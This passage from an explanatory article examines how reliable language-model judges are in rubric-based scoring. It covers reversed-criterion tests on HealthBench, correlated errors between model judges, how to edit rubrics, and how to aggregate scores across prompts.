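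Item scores explain a verdict only if they depend on what the criteria mean. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by doctors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged whether an answer met a criterion.

In one test, another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. In the other, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The researchers checked the rewritten criteria and the answers by hand. A reliable judge should change its verdict every time, but this one usually didn't:

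| Judge's two verdicts | Reversed criterion, answers by Gemma | Reversed criterion, answers by Llama | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% | 22.7% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | – | – | 17.8% |

When the criterion was reversed, the judge mostly decided that the answer met neither version. Some of these decisions may be correct. If a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and its reversal requires advice against seeing one, an answer that doesn't mention doctors meets neither. Manually checking that the meaning was reversed would not rule out such cases.

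The test with reversed answers largely avoids this problem, but the judge still did poorly. It correctly judged 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it, where guessing would give 50%. If its errors on the two answers were independent, it would get both right about 36% of the time, close to the 37.7% observed. An item score from such a judge carries little information, and an exact sum of such scores would be no better.

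Larger models did not clearly do better in a similar test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers so that the correct verdict changed, then tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On average, they gave the correct verdict on 63.3% of the rewritten answers from one safety benchmark and 50.0% from another. The study counts single verdicts, so the comparable figure for Qwen2.5-7B is about 60%, not 37.7%.

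The samples had only about ten answers each, and some of the rewrites may have been faulty. In a further test, a model edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that the transcripts broke a rubric, and people revised 14 of them. Three judges were right on 87.5% of the 16, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet, was right on 68.75%. Dev and colleagues reversed answers but not criteria, so their results don't show whether these models would notice a reversed criterion.

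Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect that the wording of a criterion sways the judge, but acknowledge that some criteria are harder to meet. Even with a perfect judge, answers will fail a criterion that requires a drug's exact dose more often than one that requires a polite reply.

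### Scoring criteria singly or together

A judge can score each criterion in a separate request or score the whole rubric at once. The main argument for separate requests is that they reduce the halo effect, which fell by about half when Sunkavalli's models graded each part of an essay separately.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared scoring each criterion in a separate request with scoring the whole rubric in one request. They tested three inexpensive language models from 2026 on 5,003 text-criterion pairs, with nearly five criteria per text. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, separate requests cost only about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric requests, even though there were nearly five times as many of them.

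Whether the language models scored criteria singly or as whole rubrics made little difference to the paper's main findings. The paper compares these models with Jev, a "decision model" that outputs a probability for each permitted score instead of text. Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons when the language models scored criteria singly and in 3 of 27 when they scored whole rubrics. Jev scored everything for about six cents, while Luna cost 29 times as much with separate requests and 16 times as much with whole rubrics. Most of the criteria were fixed for a whole data set, so the results may not fully apply to rubrics written for one prompt.

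A second model judge may add little as a check on an item score. On the scores that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models repeated its mistake 96.0% of the time when they scored singly and 96.8% when they scored together. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. A developer who wants to know whether email B's refund offer is clear would therefore do better to ask a person than another model.

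### Editing a rubric

The employee can correct a rubric before the judge sees any answers. If the employee adds "reveals no personal data about the customer" for 3 points, A leads 10 to 5. B would still win under the rule that a broken word limit decides the case, so the new item would need to be a hard rule too.

How easily a person can change or supply the criteria depends on the system. Rubric-ARM passes its rubric from one model to another as text, and a person can edit it in between. With binary flexible feedback, the user can write the principle. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles while judging, and Wang and colleagues point out that users can't substitute their own.

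An edit to a rubric applies to every answer to the same prompt, which is useful when a training algorithm compares eight of them, but it doesn't affect other prompts. To cover all prompts, a developer can add the privacy item to every rubric. However, the items shared by every rubric are then an attribute list, and only the remaining items are written for each case.

The wording also has to be complete. On six of seven data sets with graded scores, Jev and the three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that were missing from the criteria the models read. This explanation is tentative because they arrived at it after examining the errors. But the criterion "has a warm tone" does leave open how warm a short business email should be, and an editor could add an example to clarify it.

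Before relying on edited rubrics, a developer can test whether the judge responds to edits by reversing a few items, having the judge rescore stored answers, and counting how many item scores and verdicts change as they should.

Item scores are easiest to check when the item is a hard rule. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for exactly two paragraphs, and an older rubric-based judge wrongly rejected the better answer for having three. Anyone can find this mistake by counting the paragraphs. But an item such as "uses vivid language" is as hard to check as a tone score.

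### Adding up scores across prompts

With this flexibility, developers lose most of the averages that attribute scores provide. At six items per rubric, 100,000 prompts produce 600,000 criteria, many of which appear only once. A program can still calculate the share of points each answer earned, but 7 out of 10 on the email rubric doesn't mean the same thing as 7 out of 10 on a medical advice rubric. If the average share rises from 0.70 to 0.75 in a month, the answers may have improved or the rubric writer may have written easier items. Scoring stored answers with the newly written rubrics would help developers distinguish these causes.

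This matters less for training than for monitoring. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so an easy rubric that raises all their scores by the same amount gives none an advantage.

Developers can recover some of the averages by grouping the criteria. With Rubric-ARM's labels, they could see whether answers fail more often on hard rules or on principles. NVIDIA's 33,000 principles use only 1,414 different wordings, more than half of them single words such as "clarity", so counting them is practical. But someone has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues used a similarity score with a threshold of 0.8 to check whether reviewers had raised the same principle. A threshold of 0.7 would have left 95,000 principles instead of 33,000, and 0.9 would have left 11,000.
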